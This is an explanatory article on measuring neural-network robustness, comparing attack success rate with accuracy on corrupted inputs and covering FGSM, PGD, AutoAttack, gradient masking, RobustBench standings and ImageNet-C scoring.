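# Attack success rate and accuracy on corrupted inputs as measures of neural network robustness

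## What are the two definitions of robustness?

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks (functions with many adjustable numbers, which training fits to labelled examples) that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. A classifier may label a photograph of a ship correctly but mislabel a nearly identical one. This can happen in two ways. An attacker can compute a tiny change that makes the network err but leaves the correct label the same, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Sensor noise, poor focus or fog can also degrade the picture. A change of this second kind, chosen without reference to the network being tested, is called a corruption.

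Researchers use a different measure for each definition. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially correct inputs that a given attack turns into errors. Corruption accuracy is the share of corrupted test inputs that the network classifies correctly, averaged over corruption types and severities. People call a good score on either one "robustness". *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) noted that work on attacks had become so popular that the literature often used "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) reports the same conflation and adds that the usual corruption scores are no substitute for a formal definition. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*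 (Liu, 2026) says that mixing up the definitions can make compatible claims look contradictory.

### Images, distances and the error set

An image classifier takes a list of numbers as input. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of h by w pixels as a vector of hw intensities, each between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three such numbers per pixel. The network computes one score per class from this vector and labels the image with the highest-scoring class. Two datasets recur in the experiments. CIFAR-10 has small colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes, so each image is a vector of 3,072 numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly.

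The size of a change to an image is usually measured with an Lp norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, or the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For example, lightening every pixel by 0.1 in a four-pixel grey image with intensities (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 0.2. Lightening only the first pixel, by 0.2, gives the same L2 norm but doubles the L-infinity norm to 0.2. Two changes can therefore be equally large under one norm but not the other, and this discrepancy grows with the number of pixels.

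An attack works within a perturbation budget, the largest change it may make, usually a bound $\varepsilon$ on one of these norms. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended networks, uses 8/255 in L-infinity or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L-infinity for ImageNet. (The 255 is there because computers store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255.) Shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. A network's score therefore applies only to one norm and one $\varepsilon$. The norms are a convention that makes results comparable, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

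The last ingredient is the error set, $E$, which consists of all points in input space that the network classifies wrongly. It contains the test images that the network gets wrong and every altered version of a test image that it would get wrong, whether or not anyone has made that version. Most of input space looks like television static and has no correct label, so the definition needs a restriction. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider only altered versions of real images and assume that each keeps the label of its original. This assumption is fairly safe for an attack within 8/255. It is less safe for heavy corruptions, because thick fog can hide the object, and some of the errors a benchmark counts may be on images that nobody could label.

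### How much error, and how near

With the error set in hand, both kinds of robustness become short formulas. Write $p$ for the distribution of natural images and $q$ for a distribution of corrupted ones, for instance natural images with random noise added. Ford and colleagues define corruption robustness as

$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim q}[x \notin E],$$

the probability that a randomly drawn corrupted image is not an error. For adversarial robustness they write $d(x, E)$ for the distance from a clean image $x$ to the nearest point of the error set, and take

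$$\mathbb{P}_{x \sim p}[d(x, E) > \varepsilon],$$

the probability that a clean image has no error within $\varepsilon$ of it. Both are properties of the same set. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the corrupted region is error, adversarial robustness on how close the closest error lies.

In theory, a network can be almost perfectly robust by one definition and not at all robust by the other. Suppose a network's errors around each image form a thin region that reaches to within 0.1 of the image but contains only a millionth of the noisy versions. Its corruption robustness is almost perfect, but its adversarial robustness at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ is zero. Now suppose another network's errors begin at distance 0.6 in every direction and fill everything beyond. No attack limited to a distance of 0.5 succeeds against it, but noise that typically moves an image by a distance of 5 makes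 it wrong nearly every time. Whether training produces networks like these is an empirical question.

An image that the network already misclassifies lies in $E$, so its distance is zero and it counts against adversarial robustness whatever the budget. Clean accuracy is therefore an upper bound on adversarial robustness. Each test image has its own distance, and Ford and colleagues report the share of images whose distance is greater than $\varepsilon$. Other papers summarize the distances differently. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) averages the size of the smallest perturbation that flips the label. It also measures robustness to random uniform noise separately, so the twofold definition is older than the corruption benchmarks. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*,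 report the distortion at which their attack succeeds on 90% of images. A mean, a percentile and a share above a threshold may rank two networks differently, and the ranking by share can reverse when $\varepsilon$ changes.

### One perturbation for each image, or one for all

Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote down a pair of formulas in the same year, and they look like the same thing in different notation. For a classifier $f$, images $x$ with labels $y$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and a set $C$ of corruptions $c$, weighted to approximate how often each occurs in the real world, corruption robustness is

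$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}(f(c(x)) = y)\big].$$

This agrees with Ford and colleagues. Drawing an image, drawing a corruption and applying it is one way of sampling from a corrupted distribution $q$. For adversarial robustness they give a formulation that they describe as common,

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} \mathbb{P}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}}(f(x + \delta) = y),$$

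where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $b$ a small budget. Here the order of the symbols matters. The minimum stands outside the probability, so, read literally, the attacker picks a single $\delta$ and adds it to every image in the distribution.

Read literally, the formula describes an attacker who must use one perturbation for the whole test set, which is much weaker than an attacker who can choose a different one for each image. For example, suppose four test images are all correctly classified, and each has exactly one harmful perturbation within the budget, different for each image. An attacker who chooses separately for each image causes all four to be misclassified, so accuracy falls to 0. An attacker limited to one perturbation can cause only one error, so accuracy is 75%. In general, the literal formula gives an accuracy at least as high as the image-by-image one. The corruption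 formula doesn't have this ambiguity because it takes two averages, whose order doesn't affect the result, whereas the order of a minimum and an average can.

The rest of the literature finds the worst perturbation for each image separately, then averages over images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) averages the largest loss that any allowed perturbation of each image can cause, where loss is the penalty for a wrong or hesitant answer. Croce and colleagues count an image as robustly classified only if the network is right for every allowed perturbation of it. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formula is best read as shorthand for the same idea. They almost certainly meant this too, since they describe an adversarial image as a clean image with a distortion crafted to confuse the classifier.

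Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) studied the literal version in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looking for one perturbation that would fool a network on most natural images. They computed it from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, and added it to the 50,000 validation images. It changed the predicted label for 77.8% to 93.7% of them, depending on which of six networks was attacked. So even the weaker attacker did very well against undefended networks, with a budget two and a half times the one that Croce and colleagues use for ImageNet.

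### Which label the answer has to match

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted changed labels, which are not always errors. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three conventions for deciding whether an attack succeeds. Under "prediction change", an attack succeeds if the network's answer on the altered image differs from its answer on the clean image. Under "corrupted instance", the answer has to differ from the correct label of the clean image. Under "error region", it has to differ from the correct label of the altered image, which the alteration may have changed.

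A perfect classifier has no error region, so its robustness is infinite under the error-region convention. But if an attacker can alter a picture of a 3 until it really is an 8, the classifier correctly changes its answer, and under the other two conventions the attack has succeeded. A network that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust only under the prediction-change convention, because its prediction never changes, even though its accuracy is 10% on ten equally common classes.

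In practice, the three conventions usually differ little. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that they nearly coincide when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change the true label. Under the assumption Ford and colleagues make about labels, "error region" and "corrupted instance" are the same. When the perturbation budget is large or clean accuracy is low, it is worth checking which convention a paper uses.

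### Four differences between the measures

Attack success rate and corruption accuracy differ in more than the kind of picture that goes in.

| | Attack success rate | Corruption accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed perturbations | Any change within the budget, usually an Lp ball around the input | A fixed list, such as noise, blur and fog, usually visible |
| Average or worst case | Worst case: one successful change is enough | Average over types and severities |
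| Adaptation to the network | The attacker normally computes the change from the network under test | The choice of corruption ignores the network |
| Inputs in the denominator | Test inputs that were correct before the attack | All corrupted test inputs |

These differences can be varied separately. Drawing random perturbations from inside an Lp ball keeps the attacker's set of changes but drops the worst case. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) uses such noise and warns that neither kind of robustness necessarily carries over to the other. The degree of adaptation to a network can also vary. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a universal perturbation made for VGG-19 on five other networks, it still changed between 53.6% and 73.5% of labels. Comparing an ASR with a corruption accuracy ordinarily changes all four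 things at once, so a gap between the two numbers does not show which one caused it.

ASR only approximates the worst case, because finding the true worst case is computationally intractable, as Croce and colleagues explain. A practical attack is a search that may miss existing errors, so the measured ASR is a lower bound on what a perfect attacker would achieve. Corruption accuracy doesn't have a comparable problem, because anyone can compute the average by running the network on the corrupted images.

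The denominator looks like bookkeeping, but it can reverse a ranking. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues divide by the initially correct inputs to get ASR, and by all inputs to get accuracy under attack, the share of all test inputs still classified correctly afterwards. The two are linked by

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

Suppose one network has 95% clean accuracy and an ASR of 50%, and another has 80% and 45%. The second seems more robust by ASR, but the first has the higher accuracy under attack, 47.5% against 44%. Some papers define ASR differently. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divides the number of wrong answers after the attack by the total number of samples, so images that the network got wrong from the start can count as successes. By that definition, the first network would have an ASR of 52.5%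 and the second 56% (if the initial errors stay errors), so the first would seem more robust. Accuracy under attack is the natural measure to compare with corruption accuracy, because both are fractions of all test inputs and clean errors lower both.

### Two training methods and a statistic

Adversarial training trains a network on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. Mądry and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The search starts again as the weights change, so the network trains on new attacks against its current weights.

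Gaussian augmentation involves no attacker and trains the network on inputs with random Gaussian noise added. Ford and colleagues drew a noise level at random between zero and a set maximum, then added noise of that strength to the training image.

A rank correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how similarly two measures rank the same models. Kendall's coefficient is the number of model pairs the measures rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks instead of scores. If ASR and corruption accuracy rank four networks by robustness in the same order except that the last two are swapped, Kendall's coefficient is 0.67 and Spearman's is 0.8, so the two coefficients are not directly comparable.

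## What does attack success rate measure?

Attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on the images that a network classifies correctly before the attack. The network still classifies a share $1-\text{ASR}$ of these correctly under attack, so accuracy under attack is clean accuracy times $(1-\text{ASR})$.

Model A has 95% clean accuracy and an ASR of 40%. Out of 1,000 images, it classifies 950 correctly before the attack, and the attack causes errors on 380 of those, leaving 570 correct, or 57%. Model B has 80% clean accuracy and an ASR of 30%, so it classifies 800 correctly before the attack and gets 240 of those wrong under attack, leaving 560, or 56%. Model B is therefore slightly less accurate under attack despite its lower ASR.

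Making a network worse can even lower its ASR. Suppose model A is retrained and now misclassifies, without any attack, 100 of the 380 images that the attack used to break, with no other change. It still classifies 850 images correctly, and the attack breaks 280 of them, so its ASR falls from 40% to 33%. Accuracy under attack is still 57%, and clean accuracy is ten points lower. ASR is therefore hard to interpret without clean accuracy.

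Real networks can also rank differently by ASR than by accuracy under attack. In the CIFAR-10 ranking that Croce and colleagues maintain, the networks in 11th and 12th place have accuracies under attack of 66.56% and 66.10%. Their clean accuracies are 92.23% and 88.74%, so their ASRs are 27.8% and 25.5%, and ranking by ASR would swap them.

Dividing by all inputs, as some sources do, changes the figure noticeably. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Attacks*, a web page that collects benchmark results, defines ASR as 100 minus accuracy under attack and gives 29.3% for a network from 2023. With that network's clean accuracy of 93.25%, the ASR over initially correct images is 24.2%. Under CodeSOTA's definition even an attack that does nothing can score. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write attacks on published defences, reports that an attack that returns every image unchanged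 leaves 85.8% accuracy. That would count as an ASR of 14.2%. (For language models the denominator is different again, and a later section deals with it.)

### One gradient step: FGSM

Neither formula gives a method for finding the harmful perturbation. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The attacker changes the pixels to raise the loss, without changing the weights that were trained to lower it.

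The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. For an image $x$ with label $y$, loss $L$ and an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$, it computes

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

and then clips every pixel to the allowed range from 0 to 1. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel, up or down. Since the L-infinity norm lets every pixel move by $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, there is no reason to move any of them less.

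For example, a classifier might compute the score $s = -x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 + 3x_4 - 1.9$ for the four-pixel image (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8) and be correct when $s$ is positive. The score of this image is 0.5. The loss rises as the score falls, so FGSM brightens the first and third pixels and darkens the other two. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the result is (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7), whose score is -0.2, so the attack succeeds. In general, the score falls by $7\varepsilon$ because the absolute values of the weights (1, 2, 1 and 3) add up to 7. The smallest budget that works is therefore $0.5/7$, or about 0.071.

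For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds an error whenever one exists within the budget. A neural network isn't linear, and the gradient at the original image gives the slope only at that point, so a full step of $\varepsilon$ can overshoot a nearby error or end up somewhere the loss is lower.

### Many small steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one. For an L-infinity budget the procedure is:

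1. Start at the image, or at a random point within $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value or left the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from the second step until the label is wrong or the steps run out.

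In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back (the projection),

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t, y))\big).$$

If a pixel started at 0.20 with $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and is now at 0.28, a step of 0.04 takes it to 0.32, and the projection returns it to 0.30. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to length $\alpha$. If the whole perturbation is then longer than $\varepsilon$, the projection shrinks it to length $\varepsilon$.

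The settings depend on what the researcher wants to know. For their tests at a fixed budget, Ford and colleagues used 100 steps of $\varepsilon/25$, which add up to four times the budget, so the search can cross the allowed region and come back. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues wanted to find the smallest harmful perturbation of each image. They set $\varepsilon$ to 1,000, which is so large that the projection has no effect, took up to 5,000 tiny steps, and stopped at the first wrong label.

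A network that resists a one-step attack such as FGSM can still be defenceless against stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) studies this failure in networks trained on one-step attacks. With perturbations of up to 8/255, its FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network had 84.89% accuracy on clean inputs but 0.00% under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Such a network typically still resists FGSM, so someone who tested only with FGSM would have reported a low ASR when the true ASR was 100%.

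### AutoAttack and search without gradients

PGD leaves the tester to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a bad choice gives a flattering result. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that removes most of these choices. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label.
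- **APGD-T** is the same search aimed at particular wrong labels, with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR).
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong label. It repeatedly treats the boundary between two labels as flat and steps towards it.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes a random square patch of the image, asks the network for its new scores, and keeps the change only if it brings the network closer to an error.

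In its untargeted form the DLR loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. The numerator is the correct class's lead over its nearest rival. Multiplying all the scores by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, because the factor cancels.

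An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. RobustBench's documentation shows a small run of only the APGD attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which the network classified correctly. The first attack succeeded on 19 of those 46, and the second succeeded on one of the remaining 27. ASR is 20 out of 46, or 43%, and accuracy under attack is 26 out of 50, or 52%. On the full test set, the same network's accuracy under attack is 59.53%. Most of that difference is probably chance, since the standard error is about seven percentage points with 50 images and half a point with 10,000.

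The four attacks in AutoAttack can give very different results on the same model. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, compared them in 49 evaluations of defended models. APGD with the DLR loss beat the published evaluation in 45 cases, FAB-T in 39, APGD-CE in 21 and Square Attack in 17. The largest gap between the accuracy an attack left and that left by the best attack on the same model was 89 percentage points for APGD-CE, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB-T and under 12 for APGD with the DLR loss. A researcher who used only APGD-CE could therefore have reported a very weak defence as highly robust.

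AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), from September 2026, describes it as RobustBench's standard tool.

### What the number depends on

The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ probably matters most. With a perfect attacker, a network's ASR is zero at $\varepsilon = 0$, because the images are unchanged and only initially correct ones count. ASR never falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, because every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one. At any $\varepsilon$, it equals the share of initially correct images whose nearest error lies within $\varepsilon$. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, ASR reaches 100% by $\varepsilon = 8/255$. For the best defended network in RobustBench's list, it is about 21% at that budget, judging by known attacks.

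At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, every ASR curve should reach 100%. As *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) points out, the attacker can then set every pixel of every image to 0.5. The network can give the resulting grey image only one label, so it is wrong for at least nine in ten CIFAR-10 images, and the attacker can use other perturbations on the rest. If the measured ASR stays well below 100% at this budget, or falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, the attack is missing errors that exist.

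The ranking of two networks can change with the attack budget, so it helps to test several budgets. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. An attack at a single budget can also be too strong to distinguish between networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares many image classifiers, found that AutoAttack reduced nearly all those without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, so it used a weaker protocol to rank them.

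*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection. It found that simple detectors could recognize almost all of AutoAttack's images at 8/255 as tampered. I think this is a fair point about deployed systems, where a detector may screen inputs before they reach the classifier. It doesn't make the ASR wrong, since ASR describes the classifier alone.

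The choice of norm can reverse a result. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fix ASR at 90% and measure the perturbation the attacker needs as the mean squared change per pixel value. They tested an undefended classifier built on CLIP, an image encoder from OpenAI, on photographs of vegetable seeds. The required change fell from 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ at 64 by 64 pixels to 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ at 400 by 400. They conclude that attacks get easier as images get larger. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values, and the L2 norm, which is the square root of the mean squared change times the number of values, rises from about 0.15 to 0.29. Under a fixed L2 budget, this network would look more robust at the higher resolution.

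The number of steps matters less once it is reasonably large. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) cut AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40 and dropped the FAB attack, and its accuracies were about half a point higher than RobustBench's. Switching to a more varied set of attacks can matter much more. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, the best network trained at 8/255 kept 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack at the same budget. Its clean accuracy was 79.81%, so its ASR was 36% under PGD and 47% under AutoAttack.

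Restarts repeat the search from new random starting points, and the attack succeeds if any run finds an error. If a single run finds an error for some image with probability 0.3, five independent runs find one with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. Restarts don't help when no run can succeed, and a better loss can make them unnecessary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an attack called BETA that matches AutoAttack's estimates without restarts.

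Attack success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. FGSM, PGD and FAB are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients. Square Attack is a black-box attack and needs only the network's output scores. An adaptive attacker also knows how the defence works and designs an attack against it. Extra knowledge can't hurt a perfect attacker, who could always ignore it. In practice, black-box attacks sometimes succeed more often than white-box ones, which is a warning sign that the white-box attacks are missing adversarial examples.

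All this makes ASRs from different papers hard to compare. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) add that public libraries often contain reimplemented attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that computing budgets are enforced inconsistently. *AttackBench* (2024) gives every attack the same limit on queries to the model and measures how close each comes to the best known solution. It found implementation problems that kept many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

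### Why a low ASR proves little

A failed attack shows only that one particular search did not find an adversarial example. Measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on the success rate of the strongest possible attack, so measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the network's true robustness.

Certified accuracy is a bound from the other side. It is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly *and* for which there is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. The four-pixel classifier has an easy proof. An L-infinity perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can lower its score by at most $7\varepsilon$, so at $\varepsilon = 0.05$ the score stays above 0.15 and no attack can succeed, whatever the attacker knows. For a deep network, one can compute how far each layer's outputs could move and carry the range forward to the final scores.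 These ranges tend to get wider than necessary at every layer, so the proof often fails for images that have no error nearby. (Another family of certificates uses random noise, and a later section comes back to it.)

For a given test set and budget, then,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{measured accuracy under attack}.$$

If a network has 90% clean accuracy, 60% accuracy under attack and 40% certified accuracy, a perfect attacker's ASR is between 33% and 56%. Better attacks can narrow this range by raising the lower limit, as can better proofs by reducing the upper one. Without a certificate, the upper limit is 100%.

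### Gradient masking

A defence can make attacks fail without removing the network's errors on nearby inputs. In gradient masking, it does this by making the network's gradients useless to the attack.

For example, suppose a network gives an image the scores 10, 4 and 1, with the correct class first, and the defender multiplies all scores by 20. This doesn't change which score is largest for any image, so every label stays the same and every adversarial example still works. But cross-entropy depends on the differences between scores. The gap between the top two is now 120, so the network gives the second class a probability of about $e^{-120}$. The usual 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, and its measured ASR for this image is zero. The DLR loss is $-6/9$ both before and after the multiplication, so an attack that uses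 it still has a gradient to follow.

Real defences rarely do this on purpose. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) lists three causes identified by Athalye and colleagues. Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful slope, such as rounding pixel values. Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, so each gradient describes a slightly different network. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) adds a subtler cause, in which one part of the attacker's loss has a much larger gradient than another and leads the search in a poor direction.

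Standard warning signs of gradient masking include a one-step attack beating an iterative one and a black-box attack beating a white-box one. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* adds that moving to a stronger attack shouldn't cause a large drop in accuracy if the network is really robust. Passing these tests doesn't rule out gradient masking. *Guidance Through Surrogate* examined recent defences that generally passed and concluded that they might still be masking gradients.

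AutoAttack includes Square Attack partly to detect gradient masking, but this can fail too. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) built networks that masked gradients so well that the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, including FAB, mostly failed. Square Attack still worked on single networks. The paper then combined several of these networks into ensembles with a random element, which interferes with Square Attack because the attack compares scores before and after each change. The paper estimates that these ensembles come close to the best AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet but have almost zero accuracy under adaptive attacks.

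### RobustBench's standings

RobustBench deals with this problem mainly by restricting which defences it accepts. According to Croce and colleagues, a network must generally have non-zero gradients, contain no randomness, and not run an optimization loop when it classifies an image. The random ensembles would not qualify. RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, and its ranking is meant to show the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each network.

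These were the leading entries in the list in May 2026, with ASR calculated from the other two columns. CIFAR-100 has images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 11.1% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43.3% |
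| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |

Ordinary networks without a defence have 0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On the first row's task, the best network in RobustBench's list from late 2020 had 65.87% accuracy under attack. That list included four published defences, two of them from major conferences, with accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, so all four had ASRs above 98%.

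The top of the CIFAR-10 ranking hasn't changed for some time. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used a RobustBench snapshot with 98 networks for the L-infinity task, none newer than 2024. This could mean that progress has slowed or just that fewer people submit their networks. Bunzel mainly examines how much clean accuracy robust networks lose. The ten most robust of the 98 average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary classifier.

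The two sources disagree about which network is first. Bunzel ranks first a network with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. In the May 2026 list, the same network has 73.10% and is second, behind what appears to be the same network without the add-on. The list has six networks with MeanSparse, and all six score lower than their apparent originals. Most likely, someone found a stronger attack on MeanSparse and the list now shows the result of that attack. If so, AutoAttack underestimated ASR by about two points for the network Bunzel ranks first, even with the restrictions in place.

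### Testing a defence with random noise

Ford and colleagues proposed a check that requires no search. They took several published ImageNet defences that Athalye and colleagues had already shown to rely on masking, and measured their accuracy on images with Gaussian noise. The defences included JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, removing noise with a second network, and randomly resizing the image. None of them did better in noise than an undefended network. A defence that moves errors further away from clean images should usually also make errors in random noise rarer. Masking changes what the attacker can compute but doesn't move the errors, so there is no reason to expect it to improve accuracy in noise. Ford and colleagues argue that the inventors of these defences could have found the problem themselves by running this test.

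The check takes little compute because it only requires running the network on noisy images, and gradient masking can't distort it. But Ford and colleagues tested it on defences they knew had failed, so their results show that it catches bad defences but give little evidence of how often it would wrongly reject good ones.

They did find one case where the noise check would flag a network that really is robust to small perturbations. MNIST is a dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, and an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues resists small L-infinity perturbations. On images with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, it had 78.2% accuracy, against 96.9% for an ordinary network, and it also did worse on two of the three other kinds of noise tested. The network seems to have learned to round each pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are already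 close to one or the other, so small changes don't affect a network that rounds at 0.5. Gaussian noise of this strength pushes about one black pixel in twenty over that threshold.

High accuracy on noisy images doesn't guarantee adversarial robustness either. Training on noisy images directly improves accuracy on them, but Ford and colleagues found that it improved adversarial robustness only moderately. If someone added such training to a defence that masks gradients, the combination might pass the noise check and withstand a weak attack.

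## What does accuracy on corrupted inputs measure?

Noise is only one of the things that can spoil a picture. To test many kinds of damage in a standard way, Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted copies of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They wrote a program for each of 15 corruptions, in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian noise (common in poor light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (stray coloured pixels, as from bit errors)
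- blur: defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each program has five severity settings, ranging from barely noticeable to "pulverizing". That makes 75 test conditions and 3.75 million images. Where possible, the programs add random variation, so that each image gets different fog, for example. CIFAR-10-C applies the same procedure to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

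A network's score is its accuracy on the corrupted images, averaged over the 75 conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do so to state this clearly. They supply four other corruptions for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation.

### Corruption error and its relative version

Many papers report an error score instead of the average accuracy. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $\bar{E}_c(f)$ is the error rate of network $f$ on corruption $c$, averaged over the five severities, its Corruption Error is

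$$\text{CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

The mean over the 15 corruptions is the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet itself scores 100%.

An mCE is easy to misread as an error rate. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network often used as a baseline, has an mCE of 76.7%. Multiplying its 15 Corruption Errors by AlexNet's error rates recovers its raw error rates, which average about 61%. Its accuracy on corrupted images is therefore about 39%, rather than the 23% a reader would get by treating the mCE as an error rate.

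Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise and 56.5% under changed brightness, so an extra percentage point of error on brightness raises mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline would do, and any would put the corruptions on a common scale. But the baseline also sets the weights, so a different one could reverse the order of two networks with close scores.

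A network with few clean errors can have a good mCE even if corruption hurts it badly. The relative version therefore subtracts clean error first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c(f) = \frac{\bar{E}_c(f) - E_{\text{clean}}(f)}{\bar{E}_c(\text{AlexNet}) - E_{\text{clean}}(\text{AlexNet})}.$$

AlexNet's error averages 81.9% in fog and 43.5% on clean images. Suppose network A has 30% error on clean images and 60% in fog, and network B has 20% and 55%. Their Corruption Errors for fog are 60/81.9 = 73% and 55/81.9 = 67%, so B is better by this measure. The relative scores use the error that fog adds, which is 30 points for A, 35 for B and 38.4 for AlexNet. These scores are 30/38.4 = 78% for A and 35/38.4 = 91% for B, so A is better when networks are compared this way.

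This happens with real networks too. ResNet-18 has a worse mCE than the larger ResNet-50 (84.7% against 76.7%) but a slightly better relative mCE (103.9% against 105.0%).

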